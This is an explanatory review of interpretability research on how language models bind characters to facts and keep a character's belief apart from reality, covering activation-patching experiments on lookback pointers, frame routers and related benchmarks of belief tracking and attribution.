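Each range covers the layers where swapping a state changed the answer as the hypothesis predicts. A swap has no effect before the information reaches the state or after later steps have read it. The ranges therefore show only roughly when the model passes information on, which is why some overlap.

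The binding lookback explains how the model gets from a name in the question to the matching attribute, a step that Feng and Steinhardt had left open. On this account, the token for the drink collects the markers of everything the drink belongs with, and the question collects the same markers from its words.

### Why the answer "beer" is revealing

The strongest evidence for the sequence comes from a test of the answer lookback, which Prakash and colleagues illustrate with these two stories:

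- **Original:** Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee.
- **Donor:** Carla fills a cup with tea, then Bob fills a bottle with water.

Both prompts ask what Carla believes the cup contains, so the answers are "coffee" and "tea". The researchers ran the model on the original but replaced the state at the final colon, in one layer, with the state from the donor. What happens next depends on what that state contains:

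| Content of the state at the colon | Predicted answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| The word for the drink | Tea |
| Only the names in the question, Carla and the cup | Coffee |
| The ordering ID of the drink | Beer |

For swaps between layers 34 and 52, the model consistently answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. In the donor story, Carla's drink is the first one mentioned, so the transplanted state meant something like "the first drink". Later layers then retrieved the first drink in the original story, which was beer.

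The transplanted state can't have carried the word "beer", because the donor story doesn't mention it. The model must have retrieved the word from the original story after the swap. Damage to the state alone wouldn't produce the other drink so reliably. For swaps after layer 56, the answer became "tea" in all 80 cases, as one would expect if the colon held the word itself by then.

The whole state at the colon contains thousands of numbers, so the researchers also searched for the part that produces the two effects. They trained a filter to select the directions whose replacement best produces the predicted answer, then tested it on other stories. Swapping small subspaces, with 9 dimensions in one case and 30 in the other, reproduced the effects. Such a search could in principle find directions that the model doesn't normally use, but this is less of a concern here because swapping the complete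 state gave the same results without any search.

The CausalToM stories follow the same templates, so the first drink is always in much the same place, and the pointer could mean "the drink about thirty words in". BigToM helps test this because its stories have different plots and wording. In one pair, the right answer to the original story was "almond milk", the second of two possibilities, while the right answer to an unrelated donor story was "thrilling plot", the first of two. After the swap, the model answered "oat milk", the first possibility in the original. A pointer to a fixed place in the text would have been unlikely to produce that answer.

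### Two copies of the same marker

Two more experiments test the binding lookback. In the first, the donor has the same people, containers and drinks as the original, and each drink has the same owner. Only the order of the sentences is reversed, so Carla fills her cup first. Prakash and colleagues replaced the state at "beer" with the donor's state at "beer", and did the same for "coffee".

When the swap took place in layers 33 to 38, the model's answer changed from "coffee" to "beer", which would not have happened if the state at "coffee" simply contained Carla's name. In the donor, Bob, the bottle and the beer all come second, so the transplanted state at "beer" carries the ordering IDs for second place. The swap doesn't alter the question's pointers to the second character and the second container. Those pointers now match "beer", so the model answers "beer". In the film-review quiz in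 Feng and Steinhardt's work, by contrast, an option's state held its letter directly.

In the other experiment, the researchers replaced the states at the names and containers in the story with states from a donor in which Carla and the cup come first. When they let the rest of the computation proceed normally, the answer did not reliably change, because the altered IDs reached both the drinks and the question, so the addresses and the pointer changed together and still matched. When they held the states at the drinks fixed, only the pointer changed. It now marked Carla and the cup as first, while the old addresses still marked Bob and the bottle as first, and the model answered "beer". The effect appeared in layers 20 to 34.

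These two results are the best evidence that the pointer and address are copies of one source. The lookup still works when both change together, but not when only one does. If the question and the drinks got their information independently, it would be hard to explain why the same change matters in one case and cancels out in the other.

Prakash and colleagues also changed the markers for characters and containers separately. Changing only the character's marker turned the model's answer from "unknown" into the name of a drink, as expected if the model needs both markers to match.

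### When one character can see another

Carla may know what is in the bottle if she watched Bob fill it. For stories that say who can see whom, Prakash and colleagues propose a mechanism called a visibility lookback. The model forms a visibility ID from the sentence about who can see whom. One copy of the ID stays at that sentence as an address, and another moves to the later tokens, including the question, as a pointer. When the two match, the model retrieves information about the observed character and can use it to answer a question about the observer.

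In an example from Prakash and colleagues, Carla fills a cup with beer and Bob fills a bottle with coffee. Neither can see the other, so the model answers "unknown" when asked what Carla believes the bottle contains. In the donor story, the drinks are different and Carla can see Bob. If a swap transfers only the fact that she can see him, the answer should change to "coffee", which is what the bottle contains in the original story.

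| States replaced | Layers where the answer became the bottle's content |
|---|---|
| Sentences about visibility | 10 to 23 |
| Question and answer cue | After 31 |
| Both | After 10 |

Between layers 24 and 31, replacing only one of the two sets of states did not work. Prakash and colleagues explain that the pointer and address then no longer match, because one copy of the visibility ID comes from the donor and the other from the original. Replacing both sets restores the match.

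This is a reasonable reading, though the evidence is weaker than for the answer lookback. Replacing the states at the visibility sentences and everything after them transfers everything those sentences could have affected, so it should work under almost any account. The gap in the middle layers is more informative because it shows that the model needs information from both places at that stage, as it would in a lookback. But the same gap might appear if the information were divided between the two places in some other way.

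The content of the payload is less certain still. With only two characters, a payload that meant "Bob", "the other person" or "the second character" would lead to the same answer. Prakash and colleagues tried to narrow this down by stopping the second visibility sentence from attending to earlier sentences, then restoring its access one layer at a time. The swap worked less well when that sentence could not attend to the account of what the observed person did, or to the first visibility sentence. Some of the loss persisted after layer 15, by which point the characters' ordering IDs are in place. So the second visibility sentence seems to collect important information from the earlier text. The experiment gives less evidence about what that information is, but the researchers speculate that it is the ordering ID of the person observed, which the model then uses to find the right drink.

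Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, tested the role of visibility by changing the text. In their stories, two people paint the same cup different colours, and an observer sees only one of them do it. Switching which painter the observer saw changed a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's answer about her belief in 99% of cases. When the text stated what a character believed, adding a clause about what the character saw made no difference in that model. The visibility step therefore applies to beliefs that a model has to infer. Steele and colleagues have not traced this step to a particular circuit either.

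### Other models and other stories

Prakash and colleagues repeated the interventions on the other two models that had passed their accuracy test, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. Both showed the same pattern when the researchers swapped complete states. They didn't search for the smaller subspaces because that would have taken too much computing power, so it isn't known whether those two models also store the markers in a few dimensions. The comparison covers two model families and a wide range of sizes.

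All three models could still handle stories with three characters, three containers and three drinks, as long as no character saw another. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, interventions on these stories again pointed to a binding lookback and an answer lookback. But none of the models reliably solved three-character stories that included visibility, so the researchers could not look for the visibility lookback there. The evidence for it comes only from two-character stories, which is also why its payload is so hard to identify.

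On BigToM, which includes false beliefs, Llama-3-70B-Instruct behaved much as it had on CausalToM. The pointer for the answer was present at the final token in layers 33 to 51, and the answer itself appeared after layer 59. In the visibility tests, replacing the relevant sentence worked up to layer 17 and replacing the question worked after layer 26, again leaving a gap between the two. Prakash and colleagues call these results preliminary because BigToM's stories don't allow all the controlled changes needed for the full set of experiments.

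In BigToM, the pointer held the same kind of information as in CausalToM, but in a significantly different subspace. It is not clear why, since Feng and Steinhardt had found that marker vectors from one task often worked in another. A model might likewise use lookbacks for both story characters and the persona it speaks as, but hold the markers in different subspaces. The tagging account's "one shared process" would then be true only in the weak sense that the procedure was the same, and moving a marker from one subspace to the other would fail.

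In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) found a similar sequence outside stories, using Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes both images and text. They showed it a strip of panels, each containing a shape and a letter, and asked for the letter inside a particular shape, such as the star. They then replaced the state at the final colon with the state from a donor run, which had a different image and question. When they did this in layers 23 to 29, the model gave the letter in its own image at the location of the donor's answer. From layer 30 on, it gave the donor's letter in at least 95% of cases. The "beer" result showed the same pattern, with a position in a story instead of a location in an image.

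Gandikota and colleagues also tested queries and keys directly. Prakash and colleagues had only checked which attention heads had weights aligned with the subspaces they found, which suggests but doesn't prove that those heads use the subspaces. In the image task, replacing the queries of eight heads at the word for the shape made the model look for the donor's shape in 81% of cases. Giving eight heads the donor's keys made it use the donor's arrangement of panels in 83%. So the queries encoded what to look for, and the keys encoded where each thing was. These heads match a shape by its content, not by order of mention, so the result supports the general mechanism of pointers and addresses more than ordering IDs.

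### Beliefs about beliefs

CausalToM's questions are all about what one person believes about a container, never about what Bob thinks Carla believes. A model could answer a nested question like that by chaining more lookbacks, but results from larger models suggest that long chains often go wrong. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses questions in which each added layer of belief depends on a different event, so that a shortcut through one shared event would fail. With direct prompting, four frontier models averaged 73.5% on questions about one person's belief and 20.0% on questions with four layers. GPT-6 Sol, the best of them, fell from 92.0% to 32.5%. People also did badly, although they could not reread the stories while answering.

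You et al. found a pattern in the mistakes of two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. On questions with four layers, 75% of Gemma's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen's were correct answers to a shorter version of the question, with some of the later people left off. To find where these answers came from, the researchers blocked the models' attention to one paragraph at a time. For most of these errors, blocking the paragraph that settled the shorter question had the largest effect. The models had found real evidence about someone's belief but had stopped too early in the chain.

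The frontier models did considerably better when they could reason in writing before answering. In tests by You and colleagues, this raised their average accuracy on the four-layer questions in prose stories to 60.5%. Part of the difficulty therefore seems to be following the whole chain without writing down the intermediate steps. The lookback experiments don't cover this way of answering, because they trace how a model produces a single word immediately after the question.

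## What happens when there are many characters?

The stories in the lookback experiments had only two or three characters, so a model could find a fact from its owner's place in the order of mention. That becomes harder in a long list. In *Mixing Mechanisms* (October 2025), Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger gave models lists of up to 20 groups, such as people and the foods they love. They found that models combine three ways of retrieving the right item:

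- The positional mechanism uses a place in the list, such as "the second group". It corresponds to the ordering IDs in shorter stories.
- The lexical mechanism uses the word in the question. Asked what Tim loves, the model retrieves the food from the group that contains "Tim".
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that leads directly to the answer.

### Why the model needs a direct pointer

Suppose the list includes "Tim loves tea". The state at "tea" can hold a copy of "Tim" as its address, so a lookback from a question about what Tim loves can fetch "tea".

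This doesn't work for the question "Who loves tea?" The answer, "Tim", comes before "tea", so the state at "Tim" can't contain "tea" as an address. The researchers propose that the model instead copies a pointer to "Tim" forward to "tea". To answer the question, it would then find the earlier "tea" and follow the pointer back to "Tim".

To check this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues blocked parts of the model's attention in a task about objects in boxes. They first used questions such as "What is in Box Q?", where the object comes before the box. Accuracy fell to 6% when they blocked attention from the question's "Q" to the earlier "Q" and the token after it. For questions such as "Which box is the ball in?", accuracy was still 90% when they blocked attention from the question's "ball" to all the objects and boxes in the list. So the word in the question is nearly enough for the lexical mechanism,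 while the reflexive mechanism first needs information from the list.

### One patch, three answers

The three mechanisms normally lead to the same answer. To separate them, the researchers built pairs of passages in which they disagree:

- **Original:** Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- **Donor:** Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

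The right answers are "tea" and "pie". The researchers replaced the original's state at the final token with the donor's, in the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. Each mechanism predicts a different result:

| What the donor's state contributes | Answer after the patch |
|---|---|
| A position: the second group | Jam |
| The word in the question: Ann | Ale |
| A pointer to the answer: pie | Pie |
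| Nothing that matters | Tea |

The prediction of "pie" is ambiguous, because a patch that copied the finished answer would also produce it. The researchers therefore changed the donor's answer to "cod", a word that doesn't appear in the original passage. The model did not answer "cod" when they patched the same layer as before, but it did when they patched the next layer. The state at the first layer seems to have held a pointer to a word that the original passage lacked, and the state at the next layer seems to have held the word itself. The second result also rules out the explanation that the model never names a food missing from the passage.

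### Twenty groups

With 20 groups, position almost entirely determined the answer when the patch pointed to the start or end of the list. When the patch pointed to the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of the model's answers. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms explained many of the others, and most of the rest came from groups close to the one the positional signal indicated.

The models relied mainly on the reflexive mechanism when the answer came first in its group, and mainly on the lexical mechanism when it came last. This pattern held in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers tested all nine on two tasks, and two of the models on the full set of ten tasks, which ranged from chemistry experiments to Python dictionaries.

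Feng and Steinhardt's transplants, in which a country from a sentence about Carol worked well for Alice, don't rule out the lexical mechanism. In a passage about two people, each person is either first or last, and the positional signal is strong enough in those places to hide the others.

Longer lists also make longer texts, so length alone might have blurred the positions. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this by padding shorter lists with filler to match the length of the list of 20. The results hardly changed, which suggests that the number of groups matters more than the number of words, at least at these lengths. Similarly, probes easily distinguished the first and last groups by position, but the states for the middle groups overlapped, and more so in longer lists.

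### Adding up the signals

The researchers combined the mechanisms in a formula that gives each group i a score:

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i | i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals indicate. Each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive signals each raise the score of a single group. The positional signal is a bell curve N centred on i_P, so it also raises the scores of nearby groups. Its width σ depends on i_P and is greatest when i_P is near the middle of the list. The weights w_lex and w_ref also vary with the group. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

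A made-up example shows what this means for a story with 20 characters. Suppose the question is about the tenth, w_pos is 10 and σ is 2. Treat the lexical and reflexive signals as one extra boost to the right answer:

| Extra boost | Probability of the right answer | Probability of each adjacent character's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 13% |
| 2 | 60% | 6% |
| 5 | 97% | 0.5% |

For the twentieth character, with σ at 0.5, position alone would give the right answer a probability of 99%.

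The formula was fitted to a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on a task about musicians, and its probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's, where 1 means identical distributions. The researchers report this as 95% agreement, which doesn't mean that the formula predicted 95% of the answers. Using an exact position with no other signals scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 from giving every group the same probability. The formula is still a simplification, because the signals also strengthen or suppress one another when they indicate nearby groups.

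A character's marker is therefore a mixture of graded signals. It matches that character's facts best, but part of it also matches the facts of characters mentioned just before or after, even if the characters are unrelated in the plot. The model therefore probably mixes up the facts of such neighbours when the sharper signals are weak, especially in the middle of a large cast.

This is an inference, because the researchers designed the patches to make the signals conflict. The 20% figure measures how much position counts in those conflicts, not how often the model is right. When the researchers made position agree with whichever of the other two signals was dominant, the model consistently gave the answer that both indicated.

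### Longer and more varied text

Changing the wording of each group, such as from "is stored in box A" to "ended up in box A", made no real difference to the results. The researchers then put filler between the groups, such as "this is a known fact", up to a total of about 10,000 tokens. The mixture stayed much the same while the text grew about tenfold, but with still more filler, the lexical signal weakened and the positional one became more diffuse. At 10,000 tokens, there was almost no usable positional information for the first half of the list, apart from the first group.

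Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long inputs. But the filler deliberately contained nothing the model had to bind. A novel of the same length would add more people and more facts about them, and these results suggest that would be harder for the model.

### Mix-ups without a patch

Models also make binding errors when nobody has altered their internal states. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave 16 small open models eight nouns paired with eight action words, followed by 64 random tokens, and then asked which action went with one of the nouns. When a model gave the wrong action, a probe on its final state still found the right one about 32% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. The 32% is an average over 14 models, because the other two made too few mistakes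 to measure.

In a version with six pairs, the researchers pushed the model's state towards the probe's answer whenever it differed from the model's own. Accuracy rose in all eight models, by 17 percentage points on average, but the push also made 3% to 36% of the previously correct answers wrong. So in some of these errors the model's state contained the correct pairing but the model didn't use it, while in the rest the probe didn't detect the correct pairing.

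*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports much the same for longer prompts. When models failed, they usually chose another candidate from the prompt instead of declining to answer, and a probe could often recover the right value. Repeating the correct pairing near the question raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 0 to 399 right answers out of 400. Reminding the model who owns what may therefore prevent many mix-ups, though most of these tests used artificial lists.

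Models don't always do worse when a story has more characters. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) tested whether models and people could say where objects ended up after characters moved them. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were nearly perfect with up to four objects. When people answered in their own words, under a time limit, their accuracy fell from 87.2% with one object to 65.0% with three. In *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025), adding characters to stories of 100 events barely affected how well GPT-4 and R1 answered questions about one person's belief. Only a handful of those events were part of the planned plot, so the extra characters may seldom have introduced plausible wrong answers.

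### Long stories and group chats

Direct measures of facts moving between characters are harder to find for long, natural texts. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026, *Lost in Stories*) asked models to write stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and used another model to find contradictions. GPT-5 made 0.113 contradictions per 10,000 words and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 0.520, while the worst systems made more than 3. Confused names were one of 19 types of error. In one example, a patient called Michael Johnson had an identity card in the name of Robert Wilson. On average, a confused name appeared 34% of the way through the story and contradicted something from 22% of the way through. The study didn't separately count facts that passed from one character to another, so its totals set only a loose upper limit on how often this happened.

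*SocialMemBench* (Owolabi, 2026) tests whether models can track who said what in group chats, using conversations that language models wrote for groups of 4 to 30 people. On questions about who had expressed a view, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.75 out of 1 when it had the whole conversation and 0.82 when a search supplied the most relevant messages. With four memory systems, which condense a conversation into notes, it scored only 0.25 to 0.46. Three of these systems could turn "Sarah said X about Mike" into a fact about Sarah. Filing each fact under the person it concerned raised the score to 0.78. Most of the loss therefore occurred when the conversation was condensed into notes, before the model had any markers to match. Overall performance was worst for groups of 8 to 10, rather than falling steadily as groups got larger.

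Newer models do much better on the same conversations. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.37 across all of Owolabi's questions when given the full text. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2026) report in *SpeakerMem-R1* that GPT-5.6-luna answered 71.3% correctly, though the scoring differed somewhat. Very long chats remained difficult in *Evaluating Long-Horizon Memory for Multi-Party Collaborative Dialogues* (2026), which used workplace projects of a million tokens each. Owolabi notes that Gemini 3 Flash correctly answered 26.5% of the questions that required several facts when given the full conversation, but 88.4% when given only the relevant passages. That gap reflects the difficulty of both finding the facts and attributing them.

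*CL-bench Life* (2026), from Tencent and Fudan University, classifies the mistakes models make in tasks based on group chats and meeting transcripts. Ten leading models solved between 10.4% and 30.4% of these tasks, where an answer had to meet every item on a checklist to count as correct. Models most often confused people's roles, but they also frequently attributed statements to the wrong person. In one Slack channel, Gemini 3.1 Pro mistook Alice for the senior figure because she had created the channel and set its rules, although Clara made the final decisions. This looks more like a mistaken inference about authority than a marker matching the wrong person.

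### Knowledge that belongs to somebody else

A model can also give a fact to the wrong character even when it correctly tracks who should have it. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, describes a game character who speaks no Spanish and overhears two mechanics mention, in Spanish, a mirror in the warehouse. When a companion asks what the mechanics said, the model playing the character tells the companion about the mirror. To correct for lucky guesses, Zhang paired each scene with a version that had a different object and place, then subtracted how often replies named the other version's details from how often they named the scene's own.

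Across 11 models with downloadable weights, the difference was 67 percentage points for speech the character couldn't understand and 72 points for speech the character couldn't hear. But when Zhang asked separately whether the character understood the foreign speech, ten of the 11 models answered correctly in at least 87% of scenes. The models could state the limits of the character's knowledge but didn't apply them when writing the reply, so blurred positions are an unlikely cause, especially with so few people present.

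Five of six proprietary models rarely leaked in this way. GPT-6 Sol, for example, stayed within 1 point of the guessing baseline. The exception was Claude Sonnet 5.5, which reached 36 points in one condition. Leaks also occur in longer role play. *ANIMASK* (2026), which has models play characters in simulated story worlds, reports knowledge leaks in 6 to 11 of the 71 to 76 characters checked for each model.

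Small changes in how a scene is described can greatly affect leakage. In one of Zhang's tests, rearranging the description, without changing who could hear what, raised Gemma-4-31B's leakage from 0 to 62 points. Giving models only the information the character could observe stopped the leaks.

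## How does a model keep a character's belief apart from the truth?

When a model has a character repeat a conversation she couldn't have heard, it has confused what is true in the scene with what she knows. The same confusion can arise whenever a text gives both a belief and the truth, as in "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." Both colours describe the same cup, so a marker for the cup matches both. Yet capable models answer "blue" when asked what colour Anna thinks the cup is and "red" when asked what colour it is.

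### Early probe studies

Two studies from 2024 used probes to look for belief and truth inside models. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) used stories from BigToM. In one, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker replaces it with almond milk, and Noor either sees this or doesn't. The researchers followed each story with a statement, in this case about the milk. They trained probes on every attention head of Mistral-7B-Instruct, some to predict whether the statement was true and others to predict whether the character would believe it.

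Many heads, in all but the first layers, showed whether the statement was true. Most heads predicted Noor's belief no better than chance, but a group in the middle layers predicted it with over 80% accuracy. The researchers then pushed the most informative heads in the direction that meant "Noor believes this, but it is false". The model's accuracy on questions about false beliefs rose from 33% to 66%, while its accuracy on true beliefs fell from 95% to 85%. Pushing the heads in random directions had almost no effect.

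In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024) extended the probing to 12 models. They could read the truth from the early layers, with 95% accuracy even in a model with 70 million parameters. The character's belief became readable only in the middle layers, and more clearly in larger or fine-tuned models. The belief probes also lost accuracy when the prompt contained ten random tokens or an irrelevant statement about another story, while the accuracy of the truth probes barely changed. The truth is easier to represent here because the coworker swaps the milk in both versions of the story, whether or not Noor sees it.

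This work, now mostly of historical interest, showed that a model can represent both the character's belief and reality at once, but not how the model picks one when it answers. Steele and colleagues studied that question in July 2026. They call the two representations frames, and they found separate mechanisms for storing a colour and for selecting a frame.

### One slot for two colours

Each test text gives an object a believed colour and a real one, in random order. The model then has to supply the colour after "Anna thinks the cup is", "In fact the cup is" or simply "The cup is". Base models, which haven't been trained as assistants, tended to repeat whichever colour came last. The researchers therefore gave them a few worked examples first, worded differently from the test so that copying a phrase wouldn't help. When the text ended with just "The cup is", the models usually gave the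 real colour.

To find where a model holds the colour, Steele and colleagues used a method called distributed alignment search. It looks for a small set of directions such that swapping their contents between two texts changes the answer in a chosen way. Suppose the columns of a matrix R are perpendicular directions of length one, h is the state in the original text and h_donor is the state in another text. The patched state is

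h′ = h + R Rᵀ(h_donor − h)

The swap inserts the donor's values along the directions in R and keeps the original values along all the others. The search adjusts R, but not the model's weights, so that the swap produces the donor's colour as often as possible. The researchers then test R on examples not used in the search.

They trained one subspace of this kind on questions about belief, using the colour word on which the answer depends, and then applied it to questions about reality. They scored the result as

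transfer = (effect on the other question − effect of a random subspace) / (effect on its own question − effect of a random subspace)

A score of 0 means that the subspace did no better on the other question than a random one, and a score of 1 means that it worked as well there as on its own. The subspace trained on belief scored 0.89 to 0.95 on the reality question in models from the Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. It should have had little effect on those answers if the models kept Anna's beliefs in a separate store. The subspace trained on reality transferred to the belief question about as well, scoring 0.85 in OLMo-2-7B. The result held at five depths in Qwen2.5-7B, and in Qwen2.5-14B when materials replaced colours.

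The researchers conclude that a single value slot serves both frames. By this they mean that "blue" and "red" each have their own state, but the model stores the colour along the same directions in both. A subspace that only encoded the names of colours would also pass this test, and Feng and Steinhardt's split between content and marker already suggests something similar. The result is therefore better evidence against a special format for beliefs than for a newly discovered component.

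The states at the colour words also contain information about whether a clause describes a belief or reality. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a separate probe on these states told the two kinds of clause apart with 100% accuracy in layers 1 to 28. The slot is neutral only in the sense that swapping it controls the model's colour answer equally well in the belief and reality frames.

### Selecting the frame

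If the slot doesn't separate a character's belief from reality, another part of the model must. Steele and colleagues found a mechanism that does this at the last token of the question, and they call it a router. The router selects a reading of the text, not a persona for the model to speak as.

Their experiment resembles the one in which a lookback produced the answer "beer". The original text is the one about Anna's cup, ending with "The cup is", which the model would normally complete with "red". The donor is a text about a belief concerning a different object in a different colour, say that Ben believes a bowl is green. The researchers copy a small subspace from the end of the donor's question to the end of the original question. The possible results are:

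| What the copied subspace contains | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing that matters | Red |
| The donor's colour | Green |
| The selection of the belief frame | Blue |

The model always gave the believed colour from the original text, not the donor's colour. A donor about reality did the reverse, changing the model's answer to "Anna thinks the cup is" from "blue" to "red" every time. Both results held in all three model families, with 90 test items per model. The donor didn't mention blue or red, so the swap must have changed which colour the model retrieved from the original text.

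The experiments suggest that models use two separate subspaces, one for belief and one for reality, rather than a single switch between them. In the main comparison, using the router for the wrong frame recovered at most 16% of the right router's effect, and the highest figure for any of the additional Qwen models was 28%. The researchers had set a limit of 30% before they ran the test on Mistral and OLMo. The two subspaces are also nearly perpendicular. The largest cosine between them was 0.19 to 0.28, where 1 would mean that they shared a direction.

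The researchers also removed each router from the model's state without a donor, by computing h′ = h − R Rᵀh. In OLMo-2-7B, this reduced correct answers about beliefs from 95.6% to zero and correct answers about reality from 100% to 2.2%. The model tended to give the other frame's colour instead. Qwen2.5-7B started at 60% for belief and 77% for reality, and fell to similarly low levels. Removing the wrong router or a random subspace of the same size had little effect.

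A router trained on sentences with "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced" in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so it doesn't just detect one verb. It may be closely related to the pointer in a lookback, which is also present at the end of the question, but Steele and colleagues can't tell because they altered the residual stream and not the queries and keys.

The main router texts contain only one believer, which limits what they can show about how a model keeps characters apart. If Anna thought the cup was blue and Ben thought it was green, selecting the belief frame would rule out the real colour but leave both blue and green. The model would still need a marker for Anna or Ben to choose between those two colours.

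### Stated and inferred beliefs

A text can state a character's belief directly, as in the example about Anna, or leave the model to infer it from what the character saw, as in the stories about two painters and an observer. The model needs the visibility lookback only when it has to infer the belief.

Steele and colleagues trained one subspace to control answers about asserted beliefs and another for derived beliefs, then tested each on the other kind. In base models, transfer ranged from 0.74 to 0.97. So by the time a model answers, it seems to represent a belief in much the same form whether the belief was asserted or derived.

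The two eight-dimensional subspaces overlap in only about three dimensions, though, with cosines of 0.53 to 0.59. In Qwen2.5-7B after instruction tuning, transfer was 0.47 from asserted to derived beliefs and 0.89 in the other direction. The researchers suggest that tuning makes the model better at inferring beliefs from what a character saw, and so adds something to the derived representation that the asserted one lacks. OLMo-2-7B-Instruct did not show this imbalance, so the imbalance may be specific to how Qwen models learn.

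What a character sees can also conflict with what the text says she believes. In a test of GPT-4o-mini, the text stated a character's belief about an object's colour, and then somebody painted the object a different colour. When the character could see this, the model gave the new colour in 91% of cases. When she couldn't, it kept the stated belief in 84%, so it wasn't just repeating the last colour mentioned. If the text restated the belief after the visible painting, the model always went back to it, so it didn't always put what she saw above her stated belief. The researchers could not inspect the model's activations, so these results cover only its answers.

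### Paintings, memories and hypotheticals

Just as a character can believe a cup is green when it isn't, the cup can be green in a painting or have been green yesterday. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, tested whether models handle these cases in the same way. Formal semantics, the study of meaning through logic, treats them separately because they support different inferences. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier instead described them all as mental spaces. A phrase such as "in the painting" opens a mental space, in which familiar things can have new properties.

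The researchers studied three models with about 3 billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Pythia and Falcon families. They used nine kinds of context: paintings, dreams, films, the past, yesterday, hypotheticals, possibilities, beliefs and reported speech. Each text gave an object one colour in reality and another in one of these contexts, then mentioned the object again. In texts about paintings, probes on Qwen2.5-3B at the later mention recovered the real colour 96% of the time and the painted colour 94% of the time, while guessing would be right 25% of the time. The model therefore kept both colours available before it received a question about either one.

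The context marker also applies to properties other than colour. In texts that described people and things both in reality and in a film, a single direction separated film from reality across properties such as hair, wealth, height and material. A probe trained on some properties distinguished film from reality for others with 83% accuracy in Qwen and 89% in Pythia.

To test whether the contexts share a router, the researchers trained a subspace on one kind and applied it unchanged to the others. For example, a router that selected the colour in "if things were different" might also select what Alice believes. They ran this test on five of the nine kinds. A router always worked on the kind it was trained on, and it usually worked on the rest:

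| Model | Answers changed in other contexts | Transfer score | Range over three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81% to 85% | 0.73 | 0.67 to 0.78 |
| Pythia-2.8b | 92% | 0.89 | 0.88 to 0.89 |
| Falcon3-3B | 79% to 84% | 0.71 | 0.66 to 0.74 |

Random subspaces changed only 28% to 38% of answers. The researchers had decided in advance that a score of 0.7 would count as a shared mechanism. All three averages met that standard, but Qwen and Falcon did so narrowly, and each had a run that fell short. Routers trained on paintings transferred less well than the others in all three models. But a router trained on the past selected the future colour in 81% to 90% of cases, although its training included no texts about the future.

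But much of this transfer has a simpler explanation. Each text contains only two colours, one real and one not, so a router that picked whichever colour wasn't real would be enough to select a believed, painted or hypothetical colour. The models do represent some differences between contexts, since probes transfer much better within a family, such as dreams and films, than between families. Belief is no further from hypotheticals than other contexts are, however, and the transfer test doesn't require a model to use the differences it represents.

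As a harder test, Steele and colleagues also wrote texts with two unreal contexts, such as what Alice used to believe and what she believes now. The value slot again worked for both, with a transfer of at least 0.90 in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The routers did not transfer in Qwen models of two sizes or in OLMo-2. Each router always selected its own colour and had no effect on the other. The slot was also shared and the routers separate for a painting of a photograph and for a painting inside a belief.

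These results suggest that models can make finer distinctions than the one between real and unreal, and that they use a different router when a text nests one context in another. The results don't show how a model builds the new router. The search looks for whatever differs between past and present belief, so it would miss a "belief" component that they share.

Earlier experiments by Steele and colleagues produced the same pattern for beliefs about beliefs, where Anna knows that the cup is red and that Ben thinks it is blue. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the slot for Ben's belief also worked for Anna's belief about his belief, but the 14-billion-parameter Qwen used a separate router for the nested question. Since each finding comes from a single model, it isn't known whether any one model both reuses the slot and uses a separate router.

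Models did not keep every kind of context separate. When a text said that someone *might* believe a cup was blue but in fact believed it was red, the models often answered "red" for both the possible belief and the actual one.

### Naming a colour and reasoning from it

In a story, the model more often has to work out what follows from a character's belief, such as where the character will look for something, than name a colour directly. Steele and colleagues tested a simple inference by adding the rule that blue and green things go to Anna and red and brown things go to Ben. They then trained one subspace to change the colour that the model named and another to change who received the object.

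| Subspace trained to change | Colour changed (Qwen) | Recipient changed (Qwen) | Colour changed (Falcon) | Recipient changed (Falcon) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The colour | 100% | 0% | 100% | 49% |
| The recipient | 32% | 100% | 29% | 100% |

In Qwen2.5-3B, the researchers could make the model answer "red" while it still assigned the object to the person who should receive blue things. This separation between the stated color and the sorting was weaker in Falcon3-3B, and Pythia-2.8b couldn't apply the sorting rule at all. The test used only one rule and one context, and belief never conflicted with reality. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that controlling a model's answer about what Anna believes would also control its prediction of what she does next.

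### Does the model really use these subspaces?

The evidence for the slot and the routers comes from searches, and a flexible enough search might find them even if the model doesn't use them. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that in the extreme case, an unrestricted search can match any network that solves a task to any algorithm for that task, under fairly mild assumptions. The transformation the search learns can, in effect, recover the whole input from the network's internal state, work out the desired answer and write back a state that produces it.

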